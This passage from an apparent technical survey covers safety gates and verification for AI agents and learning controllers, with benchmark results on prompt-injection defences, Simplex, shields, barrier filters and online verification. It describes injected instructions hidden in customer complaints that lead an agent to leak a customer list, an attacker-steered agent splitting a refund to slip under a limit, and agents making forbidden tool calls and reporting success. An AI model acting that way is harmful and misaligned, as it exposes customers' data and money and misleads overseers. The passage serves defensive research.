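Peters-Gill and colleagues give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the contents of the data channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. The tests used no policy on the data, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

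### Rules about what influenced an action

To enforce a limit on information flow, a gate must track what may have influenced each action. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues built to enforce their Datalog rules, keeps a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the events it may depend on.

Their rule against leaks, described earlier in words, starts from facts the system records. UntrustedInput(*x*) means that event *x* brought in text from an untrusted source, SensitiveInput(*x*) that it brought in secrets, ExternalSend(*x*) that it would send something outside, and DependsOn(*x*, *y*) that *y* may have influenced *x*. Five rules then build on these facts:

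- Tainted(*x*) if UntrustedInput(*x*)
- Tainted(*x*) if DependsOn(*x*, *y*) and Tainted(*y*)
- HasSecret(*x*) if SensitiveInput(*x*)
- HasSecret(*x*) if DependsOn(*x*, *y*) and HasSecret(*y*)
- Deny(*x*) if ExternalSend(*x*), Tainted(*x*) and HasSecret(*x*)

Suppose a complaint to the shop contains a hidden line asking for the customer list. The gate would reach its decision as follows.

| Event | Recorded facts | What follows |
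|---|---|---|
| 1. The complaint arrives | UntrustedInput(1) | Tainted(1) |
| 2. The agent requests the customer list | DependsOn(2, 1) | Tainted(2) |
| 3. The database returns the list | DependsOn(3, 2), SensitiveInput(3) | Tainted(3), HasSecret(3) |
| 4. The agent requests an email to an outside address | DependsOn(4, 3), ExternalSend(4) | Tainted(4), HasSecret(4), Deny(4) |

The gate connects the email to the complaint and the database, though the email call refers to neither, because both labels pass along the links, however long the chain is. If the agent had emailed a reply without opening any customer records, HasSecret(4) could not be derived and the rule would not block the email.

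The links also matter when several agents work at once. A log sorted by time might show one agent reading customer records just before another sends an unrelated email. The graph has no link between the two events, so the gate allows the email. Before each decision, the gate waits until the graph contains everything the action may depend on, because a missing link could let a leak through.

FORGE counts everything the agent has read as a possible influence, so the rule would block even an ordinary reply to a customer, which draws on both the customer's complaint and the customer's record. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote a more precise policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its destination came from. With such a policy, the shop could permit replies to the address stored with the order and block replies to an address that first appeared in a complaint.

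Rules about past events can also enforce good procedure. In another test, a coding agent could not publish its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. The rule required the scans to come after the edits, so an old scan did not count.

*LEANGUARD* also uses the history of events, but its policies are programs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A rule can require that something happened once before, that it happened at the previous relevant step, or that a condition has held since some event. Each requirement can apply to a single customer or order and to a limited period. The shop could require, for example, that the agent looked up this order within the past hour. The gate permits a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and no error occurred. Using Lean also makes it possible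 to prove that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy.

Three such policies cover simulated customer service at a shop, an airline and a telephone company in τ²-bench, a benchmark that gives agents realistic requests along with the company's written rules. The policies total 45 rules in 583 lines. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. With it they made none, as expected from a gate that runs only the calls it permits. The 33 calls are more informative, because they show that agents break written rules even when nobody is attacking them.

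### What the gates stop and what they cost

A gate that refused every action would stop every attack, so judging a gate requires both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that agents still complete.

| Gate | Tested by | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same |
| CaMeL on each agent | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
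| FORGE, finer policy | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| LEANGUARD, read-only | *LEANGUARD* | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

The rows come from different benchmarks and models, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison within a row. Even within the CaMeL row, the two figures come from different benchmarks.

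The two FORGE rows are the most useful to compare because they used the same gate, model and attacks, and differed only in policy. The strict policy refuses any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. It reduced task success by 29 points more than the finer policy did, and stopped hardly any more attacks. Much of the task success lost to a gate is therefore due to its policy, and a team that finds its gate too obstructive should review the policy before abandoning the gate.

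LEANGUARD's large loss has a similar cause. The test gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything, so most tasks that required a change were bound to fail. In the medical part of the test, the gate refused even to register the patient. The telephone company is a fairer example, since its ordinary tasks rarely need changes. There the agents completed 75.3% of tasks with the gate and 75.1% without it, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. (In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's own message. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent reads, fell from 22.3% to 3.8% over the whole test.)

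In all 289 attacks that still succeeded against *LEANGUARD*, the gate had permitted either no tool calls or only calls that read data, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. For example, it misstated a bill or asked a customer for card details under a false pretext. The refund agent could likewise promise a customer €5,000 in a chat message without requesting the payment. To limit that, the shop would have to treat sending a message as an action and check its contents, which brings back the problem of judging free text.

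CaMeL loses performance because its privileged model has to plan before reading, writing code to handle a tool's output without having seen any of it. Stronger models are better at this, and for the two strongest in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for such designs, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction in outside material, such as a web page that asks the user to log in before paying.

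CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent because it stuck to its initial plan. Progent also completed many fewer, because its policy writer struggled to choose permissions from a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much useful work. They ran the comparison on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models would probably plan better. Even so, a plan written in advance cannot include a step nobody could have foreseen. This limit matters less for the refund agent, whose tasks nearly all follow the same few steps.

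Newer models also make the benefit of a gate harder to measure. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without one. Neither this result nor Claude Opus 5's clean record in the browser scenarios proves that the model is immune.

Computing time is a minor drawback by comparison. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE took a median of 0.72 milliseconds per decision. Tasks slowed noticeably only when a refusal led the model to take extra turns.

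### When a gate raises task success

A gate can also help agents finish their work. Reddy and colleagues studied the airline part of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's rules forbid. An agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message and may report success. They found that 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini were silent in this way.

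They added four gates, each a small program that reads the database and checks one kind of rule. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Agents also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that experiment.

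The benchmark marks a task as failed if the database ends up in the wrong state, and a forbidden cancellation leaves it wrong permanently. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly. The gains fit this explanation, since 25 of the 31 additional successes came from tasks where a gate had intervened. FORGE produced the same pattern with three frontier models. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, mostly in tasks where the gate had blocked an action.

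The benefit disappears where the tools already check the rules themselves. The benchmark's retail tools return an error when an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, so a gate has few violations left to block. Reddy and colleagues found no gain in retail, and FORGE raised retail success by only about one point. With *LEANGUARD*, retail success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One of its retail rules was stricter than the shop's written policy and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss.

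A badly written gate can also do harm by blocking legitimate calls. In the audit by Reddy and colleagues, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all the improvement, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage gate were legitimate. The shop should therefore log every refusal from the first day and check the log against the actual rules.

### What agents do after a refusal

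The agent receives the refusal in place of the tool's result, and its next move depends partly on what the message contains. *LEANGUARD* compared two kinds of refusal on five Qwen models, most of them small: a bare statement that the call had not run, and a message that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| After a refusal | Bare refusal | With an explanation |
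|---|---|---|
| The agent's next attempt was the identical call | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions that later ran properly | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With no gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. The difference in task completion between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance, but the reduction in pointless repetition is still useful. The low number of recovered actions is less of a problem than it seems, because many of the refused actions should never have run and others repeated something the agent had already done.

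An explanation helps most when it includes a step the agent can take. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading a database of drug labels. Without the gate, they skipped the approval 40 times in 15 runs. With the gate, they received a refusal, asked for approval, tried again and still answered all 15 questions correctly. The extra turns made the runs about 13% longer.

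Some agents never recover from being blocked. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed on all five attempts. The shop's gate should therefore count refusals as well as payments, and pass the case to the staff queue after a few refusals on the same complaint.

An agent following an attacker's instructions also receives the gate's explanation. If the gate reports that €5,000 exceeds the limit of €200 per refund, the agent may try 25 refunds of €200. The daily limit would stop it after ten at most. This is a good reason to write limits that hold even when the attacker knows them, and to keep secrets such as other customers' details out of the message.

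The gate could also suggest the correction. After the experiments, *LEANGUARD* took the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call and searched for a small change that would make each call permissible. It found one in 88 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds, and proved that the policy allowed it. In 64 of those cases, the change was to send the money to the order's original payment method, which is the correction the refund agent would need most often. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on task success is unknown. The shop should also be careful about applying them automatically. A request to pay a stranger's card may be a sign that the whole claim is false, and correcting the destination would then send an undeserved refund to a permitted card.

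## Keeping machines that move within proved bounds

When the refund gate blocks a payment, the money stays where it is, but a car moving at 24 m/s travels another 24 m every second that its gate blocks commands. The gate on a moving machine therefore has to replace a rejected command with a safe one while there is still enough room for the safe command to work.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unreliable controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. A system called Auto GCAS then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, with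 less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system's decision did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so the same arrangement, which engineers call runtime assurance, can also supervise a neural network.

### Why the safe set is smaller than it looks

Hobbs and colleagues also give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nobody can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish between two sets of states, where a state is the list of numbers that describe the machine, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule now, while the safe set contains only those from which the controller can keep obeying the rules.

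For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, school physics gives the boundary of the safe set. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the deceleration under braking. The car covers *vt* before the brakes bite and *v*²/2*b* while they work, so it can stop in time only if

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d*.

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, braking at 6 m/s² and an obstacle 60 m away, a car's highest safe speed is 24 m/s (about 86 km/h), since it travels 12 m before braking and 48 m while braking. At 30 m/s it would need 15 m + 75 m = 90 m, and would hit the obstacle at about 19 m/s even if it braked fully after the 0.5 s delay. The 24 m/s limit also applies in fog that cuts the sensors' range to 60 m, because an obstacle might be just out of sight. The limit assumes that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², which they may not on a wet road.

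The controller must also be able to keep the machine inside the safe set. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a machine that starts in it never leaves. The viability kernel is the largest set in which some controller could keep the machine. Designers usually use a smaller set, so the gate sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to.

A gate works in cycles, so it has to predict where the car will be after the next command. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s, and the learned controller keeps requesting an acceleration of 3 m/s².

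| State of the car | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60.0 m | 23.0 m/s | 55.6 m |
| After one command | 57.7 m | 23.3 m/s | 56.9 m |
| After two commands | 55.3 m | 23.6 m/s | 58.2 m |

The gate forwards the first command because the car could still stop in time afterwards. It rejects the second and brakes, and the car stops about 0.8 m before the obstacle. A gate that checked only the current state would also forward the second command, and the car would then need almost 3 m more than it had to stop.

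A car on an empty road can stay safe by stopping, but a robot can't stop mid-jump. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters on a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25 cm gap, in 1,000 simulated episodes each, with pushes of up to 30 newtons. With the first filter, which only avoided failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. The second also required the robot to reach the far side, which it often did, but it could then fall on landing because the filter required nothing further. The third also required the robot to stay safe after landing, and the robot succeeded significantly more often with it than with the other two.

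### Simplex: a verified controller in reserve

*GURU* (2026) traces the Simplex design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. In this design, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine, and a fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module switches to the fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of the same network share the same design faults, so two copies would be a poor substitute for this design.

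The decision module relies on the fallback controller's region of attraction, which is the set of states from which that controller brings the machine back to a stable condition. In Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the machine is an upside-down pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced. Its state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. Nesti and colleagues approximated the region of attraction by an ellipsoid,

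*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1,

where *P* is a matrix they computed beforehand. The left-hand side is a single number that measures instability. It is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. When it reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the neural network and the fallback controller takes over. The network regains control only when the number has dropped below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

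The network ran on Linux, while the monitor and the fallback controller ran in a separate virtual machine on the same chip, so the monitor could also step in when the network's output came late. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback controller recovered its balance. But the monitor checked only the current state, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their tests. That is reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it means the evidence for safety rests partly on those tests.

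Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did include a prediction, and their results show how far ahead the prediction must extend. Their robot, meant to deliver parcels along pavements, had to stay within 1 m of its path. They first computed the states from which a fallback, a simple path-following controller, would return the robot to the path without crossing that limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. During operation, the decision module predicted every 50 ms where the main controller's command would take the robot, and checked whether the fallback could recover it from there. To test the design, they made the main controller steer the wrong way.

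In simulations based on the same equations as the proof, predicting a single cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path in 4,000 runs. The real robot had to predict much further ahead.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation with one fallback controller | Largest deviation when switching between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
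| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the fallback took over too late when the look-ahead was short. The second fallback controller gave the main controller more freedom in simulation, as intended, but on the real robot, with a look-ahead of 0.5 s, it led to three violations in 43 interventions. The real robot's safety therefore depends on both the region from the proof and the look-ahead that Jäger and colleagues found sufficient by experiment.

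A neural network trained to imitate a human operator then replaced the faulty controller. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs with a well-behaved network are a much weaker test than the deliberate steering faults. The design does need little computing time. In the earlier tests on circular tracks, each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

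### Shields: permitted actions computed from a model

A Simplex design needs a prebuilt fallback controller. A shield instead uses a world model, a mathematical description of the environment, to compute which actions are safe in each state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and would otherwise try dangerous actions.

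The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that the agent ever reaches a forbidden state if it takes action *a* in state *s* and behaves as safely as possible from then on. Then

*r*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The term *m*(*s*′) is the risk of the safest action available in *s*′, or 1 if *s*′ is itself forbidden. The risks depend on one another, so a program typically starts from rough values and recalculates until they settle. The shield then blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

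One test environment is a slippery path beside lava, where the agent slips with probability 0.1. Suppose that on the tile next to the lava, even the best move has a 10% chance of ending in it. On a tile one row further away, one of the moves slips onto that tile with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches safe ground, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test uses shield thresholds of 0.01, which permits this move, and 0.001, which blocks it. In another environment, an opponent tries to catch the agent, so the calculation treats the opponent as a player in a game, and the threshold is zero.

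Risk accumulates even when each decision stays below a threshold. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk of disaster a hundred times has a 63% chance of disaster. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the risk of the agent's behaviour as a whole, and proves that its shield permits every safe way of behaving and no unsafe one. It also accounts for uncertainty about the model by using a range for each probability and assuming the worst case.

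The model is usually the hardest part to get. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's probabilities while the agent explores. The shield can be very restrictive at first and becomes more permissive as the estimates improve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does without a complete model and trains a second component to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre will end safely. This made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, but it is weaker than a proof because a learned estimate can be wrong.

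The other obstacle is the number of states a shield must cover. The jumping robot's state consists of 36 numbers, and even if each could take only ten values, a shield would have to cover 10³⁶ states. Shields therefore work best with small or heavily simplified models.

### Control barrier functions: a limit on how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function replaces the table of states with a formula. The function *h*(*x*) measures how much safety margin is left in state *x*. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the condition that keeps the state inside is

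d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the less of it is left, the more slowly it may do so. At the boundary *h* is zero, so it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never falls below zero. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) gives a general version of this theorem and applies it to two driver-assistance systems running together.

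The gate uses the condition as a filter. In each cycle, it looks for the command *u* that satisfies the condition and is closest to the requested command *u*₀, minimising ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early paper on this method.

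For the car, the margin is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop:

*h* = *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/12.

The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the acceleration. This gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *a*(0.5 + *v*/6). With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ (*h* − *v*) / (0.5 + *v*/6).

At 24 m/s, the filter would set these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
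|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40 m | +3.6 m/s² |
| 84 m | 24 m | 0 |
| 70 m | 10 m | −3.1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 | −5.3 m/s² |

A Simplex gate would let the car continue at 24 m/s until it was about 60 m away and then brake hard. The barrier filter stops it from accelerating at 84 m and then requires gradually firmer braking. A larger γ delays this. With γ = 5, the car could hold its speed until about 65 m. Even at the boundary, the required braking is always less than the available 6 m/s², so a permitted command always exists. (For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the brakes respond at once, which leaves the 0.5 s of reaction time as a spare margin.)

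Setting *h* = *d* would not work. Its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so no command can immediately correct the condition when it is about to fail. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule about where the machine may be does not guarantee that a command exists to keep it there. The right formula is easy to find for a car and a stationary obstacle, but finding one for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem.

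Kim and colleagues review methods that start from a known backup manoeuvre instead. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates one more step of the main controller followed by the backup manoeuvre, and accepts the step only if the simulation ends in a known safe set. Another, called gatekeeper, searches for the longest time it can follow the main controller before switching to the backup manoeuvre.

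These methods allow a plan only if the backup manoeuvre would work, so they can interrupt a safe plan. Suppose a car is 60 m from an obstacle at 26 m/s and about to move into an empty lane. If the backup manoeuvre only brakes in the current lane, the car would need 69 m to stop, so model predictive shielding would block the lane change. The gatekeeper method can allow it because it also checks whether the car could switch to the backup after changing lanes.

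Barrier filters also have practical problems. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the machine's state and another fallback in case the optimisation fails. Jäger and colleagues add that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors.

### Online verification: plans that end in a verified stop

On a real road, the obstacles move and nobody knows exactly what other drivers will do. Online verification deals with this by checking each plan just before the vehicle carries it out. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, repeat four steps in every planning cycle:

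1. They predict every place that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds, given physical limits and the traffic rules. If someone breaks a rule, the prediction stops assuming that this person will obey it.
2. They take the first part of the path that the car's planner proposes and add an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
3. They compute every place the car itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering, and check for overlaps with the first prediction.
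4. If there are none, the car drives the first part and stores the emergency manoeuvre. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

Steps 1 and 3 use reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach from its current one. The safety argument works by induction. The car sets off with a verified emergency manoeuvre, and in each later cycle it either finds a new one or still has the old one, which already allowed for everything other road users might do. The car therefore always has a safe option as long as the assumptions hold.

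The whole calculation took 16 ms in a test on a highway scene and 14 ms in a test on a city scene. In the city scene, a pedestrian crossed against a red light and the emergency manoeuvre prevented a collision. Pek and colleagues argue that only this safety layer would need certification, so developers could change the planner freely. They quote an estimate that road tests alone would have to cover 440 million km to show that a self-driving car is better than a human driver. That is 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars, and developers would have to repeat it after every major software change.

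Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested online verification in drives with an automated vehicle. A later study from Munich, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), tested it in simulation on situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other traffic. The goal is "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

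*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model in place of a car's planner. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks the three best actions. Reachability analysis checks them in order, and the car takes the first that passes. If none passes or the model answers too late, the car follows an emergency path.

In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right lane. The check showed that after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach would overlap with the vehicle ahead. The second choice, the same lane change without accelerating, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, avoided a collision but could not satisfy both the rule on safe distances and the rule against braking sharply without reason, so the car braked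 to a standstill.

The safe distance in that rule extends the braking formula to a vehicle ahead that is also moving. If that vehicle drives at speed *w* and can brake at *c*, the gap must be greater than

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c*.

If both vehicles drive at 24 m/s and the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the car from the earlier example needs a gap of 12 + 48 − 36 = 24 m instead of 60 m.

Lin and colleagues also tested the system on 800 recorded city scenarios with GPT-4o. On average, at least one of its three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of cases, and the emergency path covered the rest. This result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The check used the paths that other vehicles actually took, not everything they might have done. The check also left out the traffic rules, because many of the recorded human drivers had broken them.

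### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | What designers must know in advance | Computing cost during operation | Main cause of unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback controller and the states from which it recovers | Very low, after long calculations beforehand | The computed region is smaller than the real one |
| Shield | The possible states, actions and probabilities | Low once the shield exists, but large models make it impractical to compute | Uncertain probabilities force worst-case assumptions |
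| Barrier filter | The equations of motion and a valid function *h* | A small optimisation in every cycle | A cautious *h* or a small γ |
| Online verification | The equations of motion and limits on what others will do | Highest, because it predicts everyone's movements in every cycle | The predicted areas grow with time |

The last row reflects a general difficulty with reachability. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that no algorithm can answer the reachability question for every kind of system. Tools have handled some linear models with thousands of variables, but nonlinear ones are much harder. In practice, the software computes an area that is certainly large enough, and the excess accumulates with each time step. Pek and colleagues verify only a short stretch at a time because the predicted areas could block the whole road if they looked too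 far ahead.

Simplex is the natural choice for a small robot with a limited computer and a reliable way to recover. The case for online verification is stronger for a car in traffic, because the safe set changes whenever another vehicle moves. Switching between two controllers is easier to prove safe than blending their commands, though blending may look gentler. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

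Verifying the learned controller would avoid some of these compromises, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach. Partial checks are possible, and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials with a wheeled robot whose learned controller had undergone one. The safety rate was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation, but the share of successful runs fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%. That is a good result for a laboratory robot, but commercial aviation requires protection against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

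## Limiting what a model can do at all

The gates and fallback controllers described so far restrict what an AI system is allowed to do, but they don't help once someone has stolen the model. Some researchers therefore try to limit what the model can do at all, though not all of these limits would survive a theft either. These researchers prove facts about the network itself, keep its answers close to those of a narrower model, restrain how hard it pursues a goal, or ration the computing power it runs on.

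### Proving what a network can output

A trained neural network is a long but fixed formula, so it is possible in principle to prove that its output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Many networks rely on units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers alone and turn negative ones into zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

*Reluplex* (2017), an early paper on such proofs, explains its method on a toy network with one input *x* and the output

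*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 while *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that *y* ≤ 2. But the two units can never both be positive. If a program treats *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 separately, one unit gives zero in each half, so *y* ≤ 1 in both and the proof is complete. The best verifiers still compute rough bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. This is difficult because the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for a network with *n* ReLUs.

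The paper's main test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its table of advice took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table in under 3 MB. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left the situations between those encounters unchecked.

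Each network has 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case there are about 10⁹⁰ cases to check. In practice, settling about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took 4.6 days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

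Thirty-five networks violated another property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. They violated it because they tend to repeat their previous advice. On reflection, this behavior seemed acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

ACAS Xu is now a standard benchmark, with a time limit of 116 seconds per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of networks that verification tools are now tested on.

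| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The machine never leaves its safe set |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A sentence and its rewordings get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right for a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
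| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, most of the image questions concern changes too small for a person to notice, and networks trained to provide even these guarantees are less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tool could certify only 66.0% against changes of 2/255 in each colour value. For changes of 8/255, a network with the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were certified.

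The verifiers also have bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. A verifier that looks inside the model can check many inputs at once. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) define a region around the vectors that represent each word and its synonyms, then check single layers of a model over such regions.

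Most of their results concern GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. They verified how closely a simpler, more readable network matches each layer, but not how the model as a whole behaves. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that every output of one layer falls inside the region they checked for the next. At layer 6, one of the regions was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise certifies individual attention layers of GPT-2, which combine information from different words.

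Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools have to fit all their data about the network on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the work over several processors in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Even with more memory, verification would still need a specification, and no known range of output numbers corresponds to a rule like "never help with fraud".

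Where such a proof exists, it establishes a limit on what the model can do. The proof for an ACAS Xu network would still hold for a stolen copy until someone retrained it.

### Certifying that a language model stays on topic

It is easier to bound the probability of an unwanted output than to prove something about every output. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health service's chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, but provides a five-point plan when a user adds a string of odd characters to the request. The researchers want a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

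Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model *L* reads the prompt *x* and proposes an answer *y*. A guide model *G*, trained only on text about the permitted topics, estimates how likely *y* is without seeing the prompt, so the prompt cannot manipulate it. If the answer is *N* tokens long, the system accepts it only if

log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*,

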